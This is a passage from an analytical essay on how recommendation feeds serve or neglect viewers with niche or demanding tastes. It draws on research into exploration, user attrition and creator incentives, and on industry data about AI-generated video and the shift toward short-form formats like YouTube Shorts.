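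This raised the number of newly seen categories by 3.47% and the number of videos watched to the end by 2.62%. Of the videos that reached users this way, 86% came from unfamiliar categories, and people were about as likely to watch them as any other video. When the system saved videos for only one day, most of the benefit disappeared.

The method helps when the model has already detected a taste but keeps leaving it out of the feed. If the engineer's bridge talks score well but repeatedly rank below home repair videos, the method could give them another chance to be shown. It would never do so if the model gave the talks a low score. The benefits also went mainly to the most active users, whose share of unfamiliar content rose by 8.9 percentage points, while the least active users saw almost no change.

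Another approach is to explore more when a prediction is less certain. Su and colleagues tried this at Google, on a short-video service with billions of users. Their model estimated the chance that a viewer would finish each video and how uncertain that estimate was. The system then drew a random score for each video from its range of plausible values and ranked the videos by score. In an invented example, a joke has a 60% predicted chance of completion, give or take 2 points, and a little-seen lecture has 40%, give or take 15. Ranking by the predictions alone would always put the joke first. With random draws, the lecture comes first about one time in 11. If viewers finish it, its prediction rises, and if they don't, the uncertainty shrinks and the lecture stops coming first.

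In a six-week test, users of this system reacted positively to 1.25% more topics. The system also had more "satisfied daily active users", meaning people who saw something that day that they would probably have rated well in a survey.

An ordinary launch test often understates the benefit of exploration. The main benefit may be the discovery of good videos that had no audience, but once the system discovers one, users in both halves of the test can see it. Both halves therefore benefit, although only the exploring half had to sit through the untested videos. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explored their own 5% of the catalogue. One group's feed reserved some places for new and little-seen videos until they had attracted enough positive reactions. Over three months, about 50% more videos in that group reached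 large audiences, measured at thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million positive reactions.

A separate test suggested that wider choice keeps people satisfied. For four weeks, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from each user in one group. That group had fewer satisfied daily active users than the comparison group, and the gap widened over time. A company that judged exploration by a two-week test of users alone would miss both effects.

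These results are more encouraging for makers of overlooked videos than for viewers with unusual tastes. Su and colleagues focused on item exploration, which finds out whether a video is good, whereas the engineer needs the system to find out what she likes. Their estimates of uncertainty were higher for new and less popular videos but hardly varied with how active a user was, so the system was mostly exploring the catalogue rather than users' tastes. A video that eventually gets 10 million positive reactions is not niche, although it may be demanding.

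Models that analyse a video's content could reduce the need for exploration, because they can connect two videos that no one has yet watched together. For the engineer, such a model might link a documentary about a dam to a lecture on a bridge, even if only a few hundred people have watched the lecture. *NEXT* (2026) describes a system that uses a model trained on images and text to predict what a viewer might want to see next. In a several-week test on a service with about 100 million users, it increased watch time by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51%. These are average gains, so they don't show whether people with rare tastes benefited more than others.

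### When poorly served users leave

If the engineer stops using the service, the company also loses data that might have improved it for people like her. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in machine learning generally in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their opening example is speech recognition. If a system makes more mistakes with a minority accent, people with that accent are more likely to give up on it. The next version then trains on fewer recordings of them and may make even more mistakes with their speech.

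They describe the change in each group's size from one round of training to the next as

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users,

where the share who stay falls as the system's errors for that group rise. The system itself is trained to make the average error as small as possible, so larger groups have more influence.

One of their examples has two groups of users, whose ideal settings for the system are −1 and 1. A user's error is the squared distance between the setting and that user's ideal, and the share who stay is e^(−error). If the groups are equal in size, the best setting is 0, and 37% of each group stays. If the second group makes up 55% of users, the best setting moves to 0.1, which cuts that group's error to 0.81 and raises the other's to 1.21. In the next round, 44% of the larger group stays and 30% of the smaller one. Even though the groups' preferences are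 equally strong and equal numbers of new users join each group, the small initial imbalance keeps growing until the setting is almost exactly what the larger group wants.

A recommendation feed can avoid this outcome if it can tell the two groups apart, because it can then use a different setting for each and give both what they want. The example applies best to the parts of the model that all users share, such as its basic description of each video, or to users the feed has too little data to tell apart. Niche users' higher activity could also offset their small numbers, since each supplies more training data.

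The feed can also stop getting useful data from the engineer while she keeps using it. If she settles for home repair videos, her daily viewing provides data only about home repair.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose training the system to avoid large errors instead of minimising the average error. Their method ignores examples with errors below a threshold and gives extra weight to those far above it. It doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, which would be useful for a taste that nobody has labelled.

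The researchers tested their method on software that suggests the next word as a person types. Paid volunteers copied out tweets written in either African-American English or Standard American English, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the software. The researchers used 1,000 responses to simulate repeated rounds of training. Their method raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with slight falls for Standard American English. The study did not observe real users leaving or staying, and the volunteers may not have spoken the dialect they were typing.

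The method might work less well in a feed, where large errors have many causes. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that unreliable data can look like a minority group. If the engineer's grandson watches cartoons on her account, the model's predictions will be badly wrong for those hours, and the method would give his cartoons the same extra weight in training as her bridge talks.

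## How creators respond to what the feed rewards

Even if a feed predicted the retired engineer's tastes perfectly, it could recommend only bridge talks that already exist. The ranking formula affects how many get made, because it largely determines which creators get an audience. YouTube's switch to ranking videos by watch time in 2012 cost some makers of misleading clips much of their income, and a different change could do the same to people who make lectures.

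### Channels that need a minimum audience

In *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mladenov, Creager and colleagues model creators who leave a service if too few people watch them. A creator may need a minimum audience to cover costs or to feel that the effort is worthwhile.

The following example adapts one of theirs. Six viewers each watch one channel a month, and a channel closes after any month with fewer than two viewers. The figures show how much each viewer would get from watching each channel.

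| Viewer | Comedy | Travel | Bridge talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Emil | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| The engineer | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the feed sends each viewer to their best match. Ann, Ben and Carla get comedy, Dev and Emil get travel, and the engineer gets bridge talks, for a total value of 10.2. But the bridge channel has only one viewer, so it closes. From the next month, the engineer gets nothing and the total value falls to 8.2.

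The feed could instead send Emil to the bridge talks and Carla to the travel channel, which would otherwise be left with only Dev. Every channel then has two viewers and stays open, and the total is 9.8 every month. Carla and Emil each lose 0.2 a month, while the engineer keeps her 2. After two months, this policy's total is already higher, at 19.6 compared with 18.4.

A launch test could easily lead the company to reject the policy, because the total in the first month is 4% lower than with the best matches. If the company tried the policy on only a small share of viewers, the bridge channel would probably close anyway, and the test would show the drop without the benefit.

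Keeping a channel open does not always produce the higher total. If the engineer would get 1.7 from the travel channel, closing the bridge channel would leave a total of 9.9, slightly more than keeping it open. As in Beebe's examples from television, the result depends heavily on the viewer's second choice.

Mladenov and colleagues also simulated larger services. When some topics were popular and others had fewer but more loyal followers, best-match ranking left about 34 channels open on average, and a policy that accounted for the minimum audiences left 42. Viewers were better off on average, though some of the best-served ones were worse off. The policy saved more channels when each further recommendation to the same person was worth less than the one before. Someone who watches 50 videos a day loses little if one is a slightly worse match.

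The simulated company knew every viewer's tastes and every channel's minimum audience, which no real company does. The simulated creators could only stay or leave, whereas real ones can also change subject, spend less on each video or switch to short clips, and some hobbyists will carry on with very few viewers.

Creators may also not make something because they do not know anyone wants it. *Content Prompting* (2023) models a service that tells creators how large an audience they would get for content they do not yet offer. The owner of a home repair channel might try a talk on bridges if YouTube told them that 20,000 people would probably watch.

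### Do creators spread out to serve different tastes?

Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) reach a more hopeful result for small audiences in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*. In their model, creators choose what type of content to make and earn more when users engage more. The feed shows a creator's work to each user with a probability proportional to how well it matches that user's tastes. Acharya and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, when no creator would gain by changing what they make, each creator concentrates on a single type of content.

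If each user wants only one type, the number of creators making it is roughly proportional to its audience. Suppose 900 users want comedy, 100 want lectures, and there are ten creators. Nine make comedy and one makes lectures, so each has 100 users. A comedian who switched to lectures would get only 50 users, and the lecturer would get only 90 by switching to comedy. The reasoning is the same as for Steiner's radio stations, except that a video service has room for millions of creators, so even a rare taste can support a creator.

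The result changes if everyone has mixed tastes. Suppose each of the 1,000 users gives comedy a weight of 0.9 and lectures a weight of 0.1, so that total interest in lectures is the same as before. When all ten creators make comedy, each gets 90 units of engagement. A creator who switched to lectures would get about 1.2, because the feed would rarely show the lectures and the users who saw them would engage little. No one makes lectures, however many creators there are.

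The engineer resembles a user in the version of the model with separate tastes, and the nurse who watches clips but would like some philosophy resembles a user in the version with mixed tastes. In this model, a few devoted viewers can support more lectures than many people with a mild interest.

Acharya and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where 10,000 users had a mixture of tastes and 100 creators adjusted until none had a reason to change. When all types of content were about equally popular, creators spread out across them. When some types were more popular than others, many of the less popular ones had no creators.

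Acharya and colleagues also tried another common rule, softmax, which makes the chance of showing an item proportional to e^(match score). Creators then crowded into a few types even when all types were about equally popular. The researchers think this happened because softmax strongly favours the best matches. However, match scores in their model run only from 0 to 1, so a perfect match is at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely to appear as a complete mismatch. A likelier explanation is that this feed hardly personalises, so creators reach everyone about equally and make whatever has the widest appeal. If so, niche creators depend on the feed being well personalised.

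In this model, every type of content costs the same to make. Demanding videos often take longer to research, so the model is a better guide to the supply of niche videos than to the supply of demanding ones.

### Dividing effort between quality and gaming

A creator who has chosen a subject still has to decide how much work to put into it. In a model by Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, each creator makes one item and can improve its quality, which viewers value, or add gaming tricks such as clickbait, which viewers dislike. Both increase engagement. In the simplest version:

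- value to the viewer = quality − gaming / t + α
- engagement = quality + gaming
- cost to the creator = quality + γ × gaming

Here t is the viewer's tolerance for gaming, and α is the value of an item that took no effort. The cost of gaming relative to quality, γ, is at least 0 and less than 1, so gaming is always the cheaper way to gain engagement. Viewers refuse any item whose value to them is below zero. The feed shows the remaining item with the highest engagement, and its creator earns 1.

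With two creators and identical viewers, the equilibrium works like this:

1. Creators start with gaming, because it is cheaper. Once viewers would only just accept the item, any further gaming needs extra quality to make up for it.
2. Neither creator can settle on a fixed amount of effort, because the other could win by doing slightly more. Each therefore chooses an amount at random.
3. For every amount to be equally worthwhile, an item that costs c must win with probability c. This happens if each creator's spending is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

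The table compares engagement ranking with two alternatives in an example where t = 1 and α = 0.5. The figures are averages for the item the viewer sees.

| Ranking | Quality | Gaming | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, gaming free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| By engagement, gaming half the cost of quality (γ = 0.5) | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

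Engagement ranking leads creators to make higher-quality items than random recommendation does, but viewers don't benefit because gaming cancels the extra quality. Random recommendation gives creators no reason to make any effort, yet viewers are better off with the items it produces. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this is always so when viewers are identical and α is above zero. When viewers differ in their tolerance for gaming, engagement ranking sometimes does better than random recommendation.

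When gaming takes more effort, quality falls, from 0.67 to 0.28 in the example. Creators still need gaming to win, but an appearance in the feed is worth only 1 to them, so the more effort gaming takes, the less they put into quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that services could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as X has, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. In the example, though, viewers gain nothing from the higher quality, because creators also add more gaming.

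Engagement ranking can also produce low quality when viewers vary widely in their tolerance for gaming. Each item can then realistically compete for only one group, so creators put in only as much effort as that group is worth. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with N such groups in which average quality is at most 1/N, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking. With enough groups, engagement can also be lower than under quality ranking, in which case a company that cared only about engagement would do better to rank by quality. If viewers are identical, however, engagement ranking always produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking.

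This model assumes that everyone agrees on what quality is, so it cannot show whether ranking by quality would help the engineer, whose idea of a good video few people share. It also assumes that viewers can judge an item before choosing it. In Cunningham's model of headlines, viewers cannot do this, and dishonest publishers profit as a result.

When viewers are identical and gaming takes some effort, the model predicts that better items contain at least as much gaming as worse ones, because viewers put up with more of it in a good item. A careful lecture on a bridge collapse might therefore have an alarming thumbnail. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in tweets from a survey by Milli and colleagues, using readers' ratings of the author's anger to measure gaming and the number of likes to measure quality. The correlation was positive but weak: 0.13 in the engagement-ranked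 feeds and 0.09 in the newest-first ones. Likes are a poor measure of quality, since people may like an angry tweet because they are angry too.

### Hiding some of the most popular creators

*The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, describes an experiment on how recommendations affect people's willingness to make videos. It took place on a short-video service the paper calls "Platform V", which reportedly had more than 380 million daily users in 2023. For eight days in January 2021, the service stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators to one-tenth of its users, while another tenth kept the usual feed. As a result, the creators shown to the first group had about 26% fewer followers on average than those shown to the second.

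Zeng and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from the two groups who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month. Those with the altered feed spent 1.34% less time watching but uploaded 2.71% more videos, or 2.39% more before the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. Their videos showed no clear difference in likes, comments or shares over the next two years.

People who watched less may have had more time to make videos. Seeing creators who were less popular may also have made success look more achievable. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

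As with exploration, an ordinary launch test would not detect any benefit from the extra videos, because users in both test groups could watch them. Using a model fitted to the data, Zeng and colleagues estimate that, for several groups of users, the service would often do best by recommending less popular creators if it counted uploads as well as viewing.

The experiment is good evidence that recommendations affect how much people upload, but weaker evidence about demanding content. Less popular creators do not necessarily make niche or difficult videos. The service did not pay its creators, and most of its videos lasted from a few seconds to a few minutes, so professional documentary makers might respond differently. Participants were typical of the users who made about 90% of the service's videos but did only 30% of the viewing, so the results are little guide to people who only watch.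 Zeng and colleagues also did not report whether the creators who gained viewers stayed longer or made more videos, which is the question Mladenov's model addresses.

### Cheap supply from AI

AI video generators have lowered the cost of making videos, especially for people who are not particular about what they publish. A clip that earns two cents per view would need 2,500 views to break even if it cost $50 to make, but only 25 if AI cut the cost to 50 cents.

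Animation generators could help small audiences too. An engineer with slides and a webcam could now add an animation of how a bridge failed, which once required a specialist. But a creator who checks the animation against the accident report saves less time than one who publishes whatever the generator produces.

In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate that specialised text-to-video services will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026. They monitored two services and added figures that six other providers had published. Grok Imagine accounts for about 3.8 billion of the videos. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues cite 3.7 million daily uploads to YouTube in 2024, or about 1.4 billion a year. The 2026 estimate counts generated videos, many of which people may never have posted, and does not measure their quality. Each video used about 100 watt-hours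 of electricity, including training and overheads, which would cost about one cent at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

Some channels make money by publishing in bulk. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) reproduces a Guardian report on more than 150 anonymous channels that used AI scripts to attack Britain's Labour government. Their more than 56,000 videos attracted almost 1.2 billion views in 2025, an average of about 21,000 each. An audience of that size, close to the 20,000 in the earlier example of bridge talks, would not pay for a film crew but is plenty for a video that costs almost nothing to make.

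A feed can filter out much of a flood of poor videos. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, when creators can game engagement for free, increasing their number from two to 100 lowers the average quality of the videos they make from 0.5 to 0.01. The average quality of the videos shown falls much less, from 0.67 to 0.50, because most of the bad ones never appear. But the model assumes that the feed can perfectly predict engagement for every video. On a real service, a lecture by an unknown engineer has to compete with all the other new videos for trial showings.

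The best-known figures on how much AI video reaches viewers come from Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools and so benefits from video makers' attention. For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing used data from October 2025 to look for "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality AI content made to attract views or sway opinion. Down (2025) reports in the Guardian article *Going down the tubes* that Kapwing surveyed the 100 most popular channels in every country, 15,000 in total, and found 278 that contained only AI slop. These channels had more than 63 billion views and earned about $117 million a year.

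The earnings are estimates based on view counts and an average payment per thousand views, so they may be wrong for any particular channel. If they are roughly right, successful channels earn far more than most people's wages. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* cites the journalist Max Read's finding that most producers live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Ukraine, where they could earn more from YouTube than from a typical job. The survey covered only popular channels, so it does not show how many others earned almost nothing.

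Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and looked at the first 500 Shorts in its feed. It classed 104 (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", its term for compulsive, nonsensical videos, which are often made with AI. This was a single account, and the videos watched on it may have influenced what the feed showed next, so another new account might have had quite different results. The test also shows what the feed recommends when it has no viewing history to use, and the engineer's feed may contain much less AI video. Kapwing acknowledges that it could not tell whether the ranking favoured these videos or people were just uploading a lot of them.

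A Guardian analysis of July 2025 figures, described in RMIT's *The Repost #08* (2025), found that nearly 10% of the world's fastest-growing YouTube channels showed only AI-generated content. This suggests that such channels can attract large audiences, but fast-growing channels are not typical of what people watch. YouTube has since removed 130,000 low-quality channels in six months, according to a New York Times report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026).

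In June 2026 Kapwing published a similar test of TikTok. *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that 59% of the videos in a new account's For You feed were AI slop. Kapwing also examined about 10,000 TikTok videos in 20 categories. Children's videos had the most AI slop, followed by science and education, health, and history, according to *TikTok kaže trikrat več UI-brozge kot YouTube* in the Slovenian magazine *Monitor*. The pattern was quite different in categories where a person has to appear on screen.

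If those results are typical, cheap AI video is especially common in some of the subjects that viewers who want demanding content are likely to look for. A generated clip about a bridge collapse may have the same title, topic and pictures as a careful talk. If the engineer watches half of it before noticing the mistakes, a feed that ranks by watch time may recommend more like it.

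## Why platforms add short video and what happens to longer work

Many of the AI clips that Kapwing counted were in YouTube Shorts. YouTube launched this feed in September 2020 inside a service that people already used for lectures, documentaries and other long videos. Instagram similarly added Reels, its short-video format, to an app best known for photographs.

### The companies' stated reasons

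YouTube tested Shorts in India first, announcing clips of up to 15 seconds that people could film with only a phone and watch "in the spare minutes of the day". It hoped that people who already made phone videos would build an audience on YouTube. Shorts was soon competing with TikTok for creators. When Shorts reached the United States, YouTube said it was reconsidering how creators could earn money from them, and it later agreed to share advertising revenue. Yurieff, in *YouTube Ups Ante in Short-Form Video Wars*, suggested that the offer might attract creators who had found few ways to earn money on TikTok. By April 2023, Google's chief business officer was calling Shorts the "number one" focus for YouTube's long-term growth, according to Fortune (2023).

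Meta was more open about what it would give up. In October 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company would focus on adults aged 18 to 29 "rather than optimizing for the larger number of older people", according to CBS News' *Facebook's new business plan*. He said that Meta's services had come to best suit the majority of their users rather than young adults. According to the journalist Goodfellow, Zuckerberg also called TikTok one of the most effective competitors Meta had ever faced and warned that the new focus would involve trade-offs.

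Meta described some of those trade-offs in its *Fourth Quarter 2021 Results Conference Call* (2022). Zuckerberg said that Meta was putting young adults ahead of "optimizing overall engagement", and that Reels was taking time from the main Facebook feed and other places that earned more. Reels showed fewer ads than those places, but Meta expected the gap to narrow, as it had after an earlier shift to Stories, its format for posts that disappear after a day.

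Meta was therefore willing to lose some engagement and revenue for a time to win an audience it feared losing to TikTok. This is close to an open statement of the marginal-user argument. Companies have legal reasons not to mislead investors, so the call is better evidence of motives than a launch announcement, although Zuckerberg also had an interest in presenting weak advertising growth as a deliberate choice. But the older users he had in mind did not necessarily want demanding content, and many probably wanted family photographs.

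### Short video on subscription services

Services that charge for access have copied the format too. The New York Times added a Watch tab to its app, where users swipe through vertical clips made by the newspaper's own journalists. The clips cover news, cooking, sport and product reviews. *New York Times’ Watch tab could offer brands a new high-trust video*, by the market research firm EMARKETER, reports that the newspaper planned to start testing advertisements in the tab in early 2026. EMARKETER expected the tab to increase time spent in the app, and noted that only 12% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had paid for news in the previous year.

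Clips for the Watch tab take up journalists' time, so they can affect readers who ignore the tab and come for long investigations. As with the newspapers that Waldfogel studied, what one group of readers gets depends partly on where the paper assigns its staff.

Disney announced a personalised feed of vertical video for the Disney+ phone app, intended to encourage daily use. StreamTV Insider's *Social video presents competition, opportunity for streamers* reports that the app of Disney's sports channel, ESPN, already had a similar feature, and that the streaming service Fox One also has a feed of clips. A subscription service needs to attract new customers and keep existing ones. Disney also owns the films and series its clips come from, so it benefits when a clip leads someone to watch the longer work.

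### Three possible effects on existing viewers

A new format may sit in a separate tab that existing viewers can ignore, or it may take up screen space that used to show longer videos. It may also lead creators to make clips instead of longer work.

A separate tab for short videos does almost no harm to the retired engineer who watches bridge talks. It may still be bad for the nurse who intends to study philosophy, because the clips are now one tap away from the lectures. If the homepage shows fewer long videos, the engineer could lose her talks even though the system predicts her tastes as well as before. If the people who make the talks switch to clips, changing the layout or ranking formula can't bring the talks back.

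YouTube Shorts could have all three effects. Shorts has its own tab, but YouTube also put a row of short videos on the homepage and later began suggesting Shorts beside regular videos. In *From the CEO* (2026), YouTube reported 200 billion Shorts views a day, promised viewers "long-form, Shorts, music videos, livestreams, podcasts and more" on every screen, and said it planned to add image posts to the Shorts feed. Some users can limit or hide Shorts, which reduces the first two effects but not the third.

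### Instagram's retreat

In 2022 Instagram tried changing its main feed instead of adding a tab. A small percentage of users got a version that filled the screen with one photo or video at a time. Instagram was also showing users more posts from accounts they did not follow. Many people objected, and Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian shared a meme asking the company to "Make Instagram Instagram again". In July, Instagram said it would end the full-screen test and temporarily show fewer recommended posts.

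In an interview for Platformer's *Instagram walks back its changes*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said users had four separate complaints: the full-screen design, the growth of video, posts from strangers, and creators reaching fewer people. He gave way on the design because people were frustrated and "the usage data isn't great". He reduced recommendations because too few of them delighted people, but expected to increase them again once Instagram's predictions improved. He did not give way on video, which people were increasingly watching and sharing. Time spent on Reels had risen by 30% in the latest quarter.

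The episode shows that existing users can stop a change they dislike, at least when their behaviour matches their complaints. The interviewer, Casey Newton, pointed out that Facebook had kept its News Feed despite heavy criticism because people were spending much more time on the site. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, spending more time on the site did not necessarily mean that people valued it more.

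Newton also asked whether people preferred video only because Instagram had pushed it. Mosseri thought the company was responsible for a minority of the shift. He pointed to India, where the phone company Jio had offered free mobile data for what he recalled as nine months, forcing its rivals to cut prices. People spent far more time online, and video grew faster than everything else.

The Indian example is good evidence that many people want video once they can afford the data, but much weaker evidence of which videos they want. Cheap data makes both hour-long lectures and 15-second jokes easier to watch on a phone, and it does not make people prefer recommended posts from strangers to posts from friends.

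### Space on YouTube's homepage

YouTube's homepage typically opened with ten long videos in 2024 and six by early 2025, according to Marcus Jones, a consultant who advises on YouTube. Net Influencer's *YouTube Distribution Is Tilting Toward Shorts, Pressuring Long-Form Reach, Data Suggests* reports that Jones later found only two or three in several regions, with Shorts filling most of the remaining space.

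A talk on bridges that ranked eighth among the long videos chosen for the engineer would have appeared on her opening screen in 2024. With only three places for long videos, she would have to scroll to find it. Viewers whose tastes are hard to predict would lose most from this change, because the system has to recommend more videos to them before it includes one they want.

Jones also examined data from more than 500 channels. Creators who used to average about 150,000 views per long video were getting closer to 60,000. His data suggested that a smaller group of channels was getting more of the views, so he did not conclude that people were watching fewer long videos in total.

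These are a consultant's figures, and YouTube has not publicly addressed them. The number of videos on a homepage also depends on screen size and on which test versions a user gets. Creators whose views had fallen may have been more willing to share their data, which would make the decline look larger than it was.

Other industry data suggest that a change in ranking can have a large effect without any change in layout. Little Dot Studios, which produces and distributes online video, manages more than 800 YouTube channels. Tubefilter's *Little Dot’s new data digs into YouTube viewer habits across video lengths* (2026) reports how videos longer than two hours performed on those channels. In 2023 and 2024, a two-hour video earned on average 100 times as much as a 20-minute one. YouTube updated its recommendation system in January 2025, and within three months views of the very long videos were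 more than 90% below their 2024 average. The average length of the videos YouTube recommended fell from 80 minutes to 40.

Audiences' tastes rarely change that quickly, so if Little Dot has the dates right, the update probably caused most of the fall. But the figures don't show that Shorts took the lost views, since YouTube might have recommended 20-minute videos instead. A Little Dot director told Tubefilter that YouTube had publicly recognised that it "leaned too hard into Shorts", but the article doesn't quote YouTube saying so. By the end of 2025, average views per video had become similar for short, long and very long videos.

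Many of the very long videos were compilations or whole runs of television episodes, which are not necessarily demanding. The update may have done little harm to a 50-minute lecture, and could even have helped it by removing a three-hour compilation from the same list.

### What creators upload

*Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube* (Violot, Elmas and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how Shorts changed creators' output. One member of the team worked for Google, which owns YouTube. The team searched YouTube for 50 common TikTok subjects, such as cooking, and found 70,712 channels that had posted at least one Short. They then collected data on all 9.9 million Shorts and 6.9 million regular videos that those channels uploaded in 2021 and 2022. Shorts could last up to 60 seconds at the time.

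| Category | Videos collected | Share that were Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 385,000 | 76.5% |
| People and blogs (the default) | 5.7 million | 74.3% |
| Science and technology | 340,000 | 51.2% |
| Education | 1.8 million | 43.8% |
| News and politics | 766,000 | 14.4% |
| All categories | 16.7 million | 59% |

Creators mainly used Shorts for light entertainment, but Shorts also made up more than two-fifths of the education videos. Viewers might look for demanding work in education, and although a Short can be demanding, it cannot replace a course.

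Together, these channels uploaded about the same number of regular videos each week over the two years, while the number of Shorts rose until mid-2022. Education and science kept a steady share of the regular videos, and the share for news and politics rose. If Shorts had driven out longer work altogether, the number of regular videos and these categories' shares of them should have fallen.

Yet the average channel uploaded fewer regular videos over time. Both findings can be true because a few very active channels produce much of the total. For example, if a news organisation increases its output from 50 regular videos a week to 54, while four small channels each cut theirs from two to one, the total stays at 58 even though four of the five channels have halved their output. New channels can also replace what older ones stop making.

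The average channel's output may matter more to the engineer than the total, because four extra news reports do not make up for a retired professor posting one bridge talk a week instead of two.

It is hard to tell how far Shorts caused the decline. Many channels slow down as their owners lose interest or run out of ideas, and Violot and colleagues had no comparison group of channels that never posted a Short. Their method also leaves out lecturers who never used the format, so it probably overstates the change across YouTube.

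Short video may also change which subjects people cover and who finds an audience. *Shorter Is Different* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 248 million videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, with videos on Bilibili, a Chinese service for longer work. Videos about daily life were over-represented on Kuaishou relative to videos about particular interests, and ordinary creators had a better chance of making a hit there. The second finding fits YouTube's stated aim of helping new creators. But the two services also have different users and histories, so video length may not explain these differences.

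A platform can also pay creators to make longer videos. In 2023 TikTok introduced a programme that paid eligible creators for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compared random samples of 10,000 videos from before and after the change. The number longer than a minute rose from 39 to 103, though 99% of the videos in the later sample were still shorter. The increase suggests that creators respond to payment rules as well as to ranking, and that a company could get more long videos by paying for them, without changing anyone's feed. However, other things may have changed over the same period.

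### Shorts get more views, but from whom?

View counts give creators a clear reason to make Shorts. By the end of 2022, the average Short had five or six times as many views as the average regular video. Within the same channel, the gap looked far wider, with Shorts getting about 110 times as many views on average.

The second figure is a misleading guide to what a typical creator can expect. Violot and colleagues divided the average views of each channel's Shorts by the average views of its regular videos, then averaged these ratios across channels, so a few extreme channels can dominate the result. If Shorts got as many views as regular videos on 99 channels and 11,000 times as many on one, the average would be about 111.

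The median, or middle value, is more useful here because a few hits hardly affect it. Regular videos lasting 10 to 30 minutes had a median of 5,800 views, compared with 1,986 for Shorts. The most successful Shorts raised the average for their format far above its median.

The difference in viewing time would be larger than the difference in views. If people watched eight minutes of a typical 20-minute video, 5,800 views would add up to about 770 hours, while 1,986 views of a Short at 30 seconds each would add up to less than 17 hours. This comparison doesn't show that making a video longer attracts viewers, because experienced creators with established audiences may be more likely to make 20-minute videos.

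Education was a partial exception to the success of Shorts. In the second half of 2022, education Shorts averaged 4.3 times as many views as regular education videos, compared with 5.2 times across all categories. Violot and colleagues took this as a sign that people still preferred regular videos for learning. The preference looks modest, since Shorts were well ahead in education too, and viewers can watch many clips in the time one lesson takes.

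### Did long videos lose their audience?

Rajendran, Creusy and Garnes (2024), in *Shorts on the Rise*, looked for a direct effect of Shorts on longer videos. They chose 250 YouTube creators who each had at least 100,000 subscribers, eight Shorts and eight long videos. For each channel, they compared the long videos released before its first Short with those released afterwards. Long-form views fell by a mean of 743,589 per channel (p = 0.011). If nothing had changed, a difference at least this strong would appear by chance about 1% of the time.

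A low p-value can help rule out chance, but not other explanations. The study had no control group of similar creators who never made Shorts. Those creators' long videos might have lost views too, for example because viewing fell after the pandemic or more channels were competing for the same audience. Some creators may also have turned to Shorts because their long videos were already losing viewers.

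The correction for age is another weakness. Older videos have had more time to collect views, so Rajendran and colleagues adjusted each count with the formula

adjusted views = views / (days since release)^0.05.

This correction barely changes the comparison. Suppose two videos are equally popular, but one has 1.5 million views after 2,000 days online and the other has 1 million after 200 days. The correction lowers the older video's count by only 11% relative to the newer one's, so the newer video still appears to have 25% fewer views. Rajendran and colleagues said they chose the value 0.05 "experimentally", but did not explain how.

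The size of the fall is also hard to interpret. The average long video in the sample had 755,128 views, only slightly more than the mean fall. A few very large channels probably account for much of the fall. When the researchers grouped creators by size, it was statistically significant only for those with more than five million subscribers. All three authors worked for Upfluence, an influencer marketing company, and they concluded that creators needed new ways to earn money. Their affiliation is a reason to want an independent check, though not to dismiss their data.

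In Violot and colleagues' much larger sample, the median number of views for regular videos rose during 2021 and then levelled off, although the mean slowly declined. The most popular long videos may have lost viewers while the typical one did not, which would also fit Rajendran and colleagues' result for very large channels.

Even taken at face value, their results suggest that short video harmed demanding subjects less than other subjects. Views of long videos fell sharply in entertainment and lifestyle but much less in education and news. A 30-second joke competes directly with a comic sketch, but a short clip may not be enough for someone who needs to understand compound interest.

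More recent figures come mostly from companies that sell services to creators or advertisers. In *Are YouTube viewers treating long-form videos like Shorts?* (2026), Tubefilter reports a study in which Metricool, a company that sells social media tools, examined about 800,000 videos from 71,000 accounts. Views of long videos had risen by 76% in a year, so total viewing of them does not seem to have collapsed, at least among these accounts. Views of Shorts had more than doubled, and 61% of all views came from the Shorts feed.

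Watch time for long videos rose by only 11%, so the average time per view fell by about 37%. Tubefilter interprets this as a sign that attention has declined and people now treat long videos like Shorts. But the average could fall without anyone's attention changing. Suppose 100 people each watch 20 minutes of a lecture, for a total of 2,000 minutes. The feed then shows the lecture to more people, and 76 of them click and leave after about three minutes. Views rise by 76%, total watch time rises by 11% and the average falls to less than 13 minutes, even though the original 100 viewers still watch 20 minutes each.

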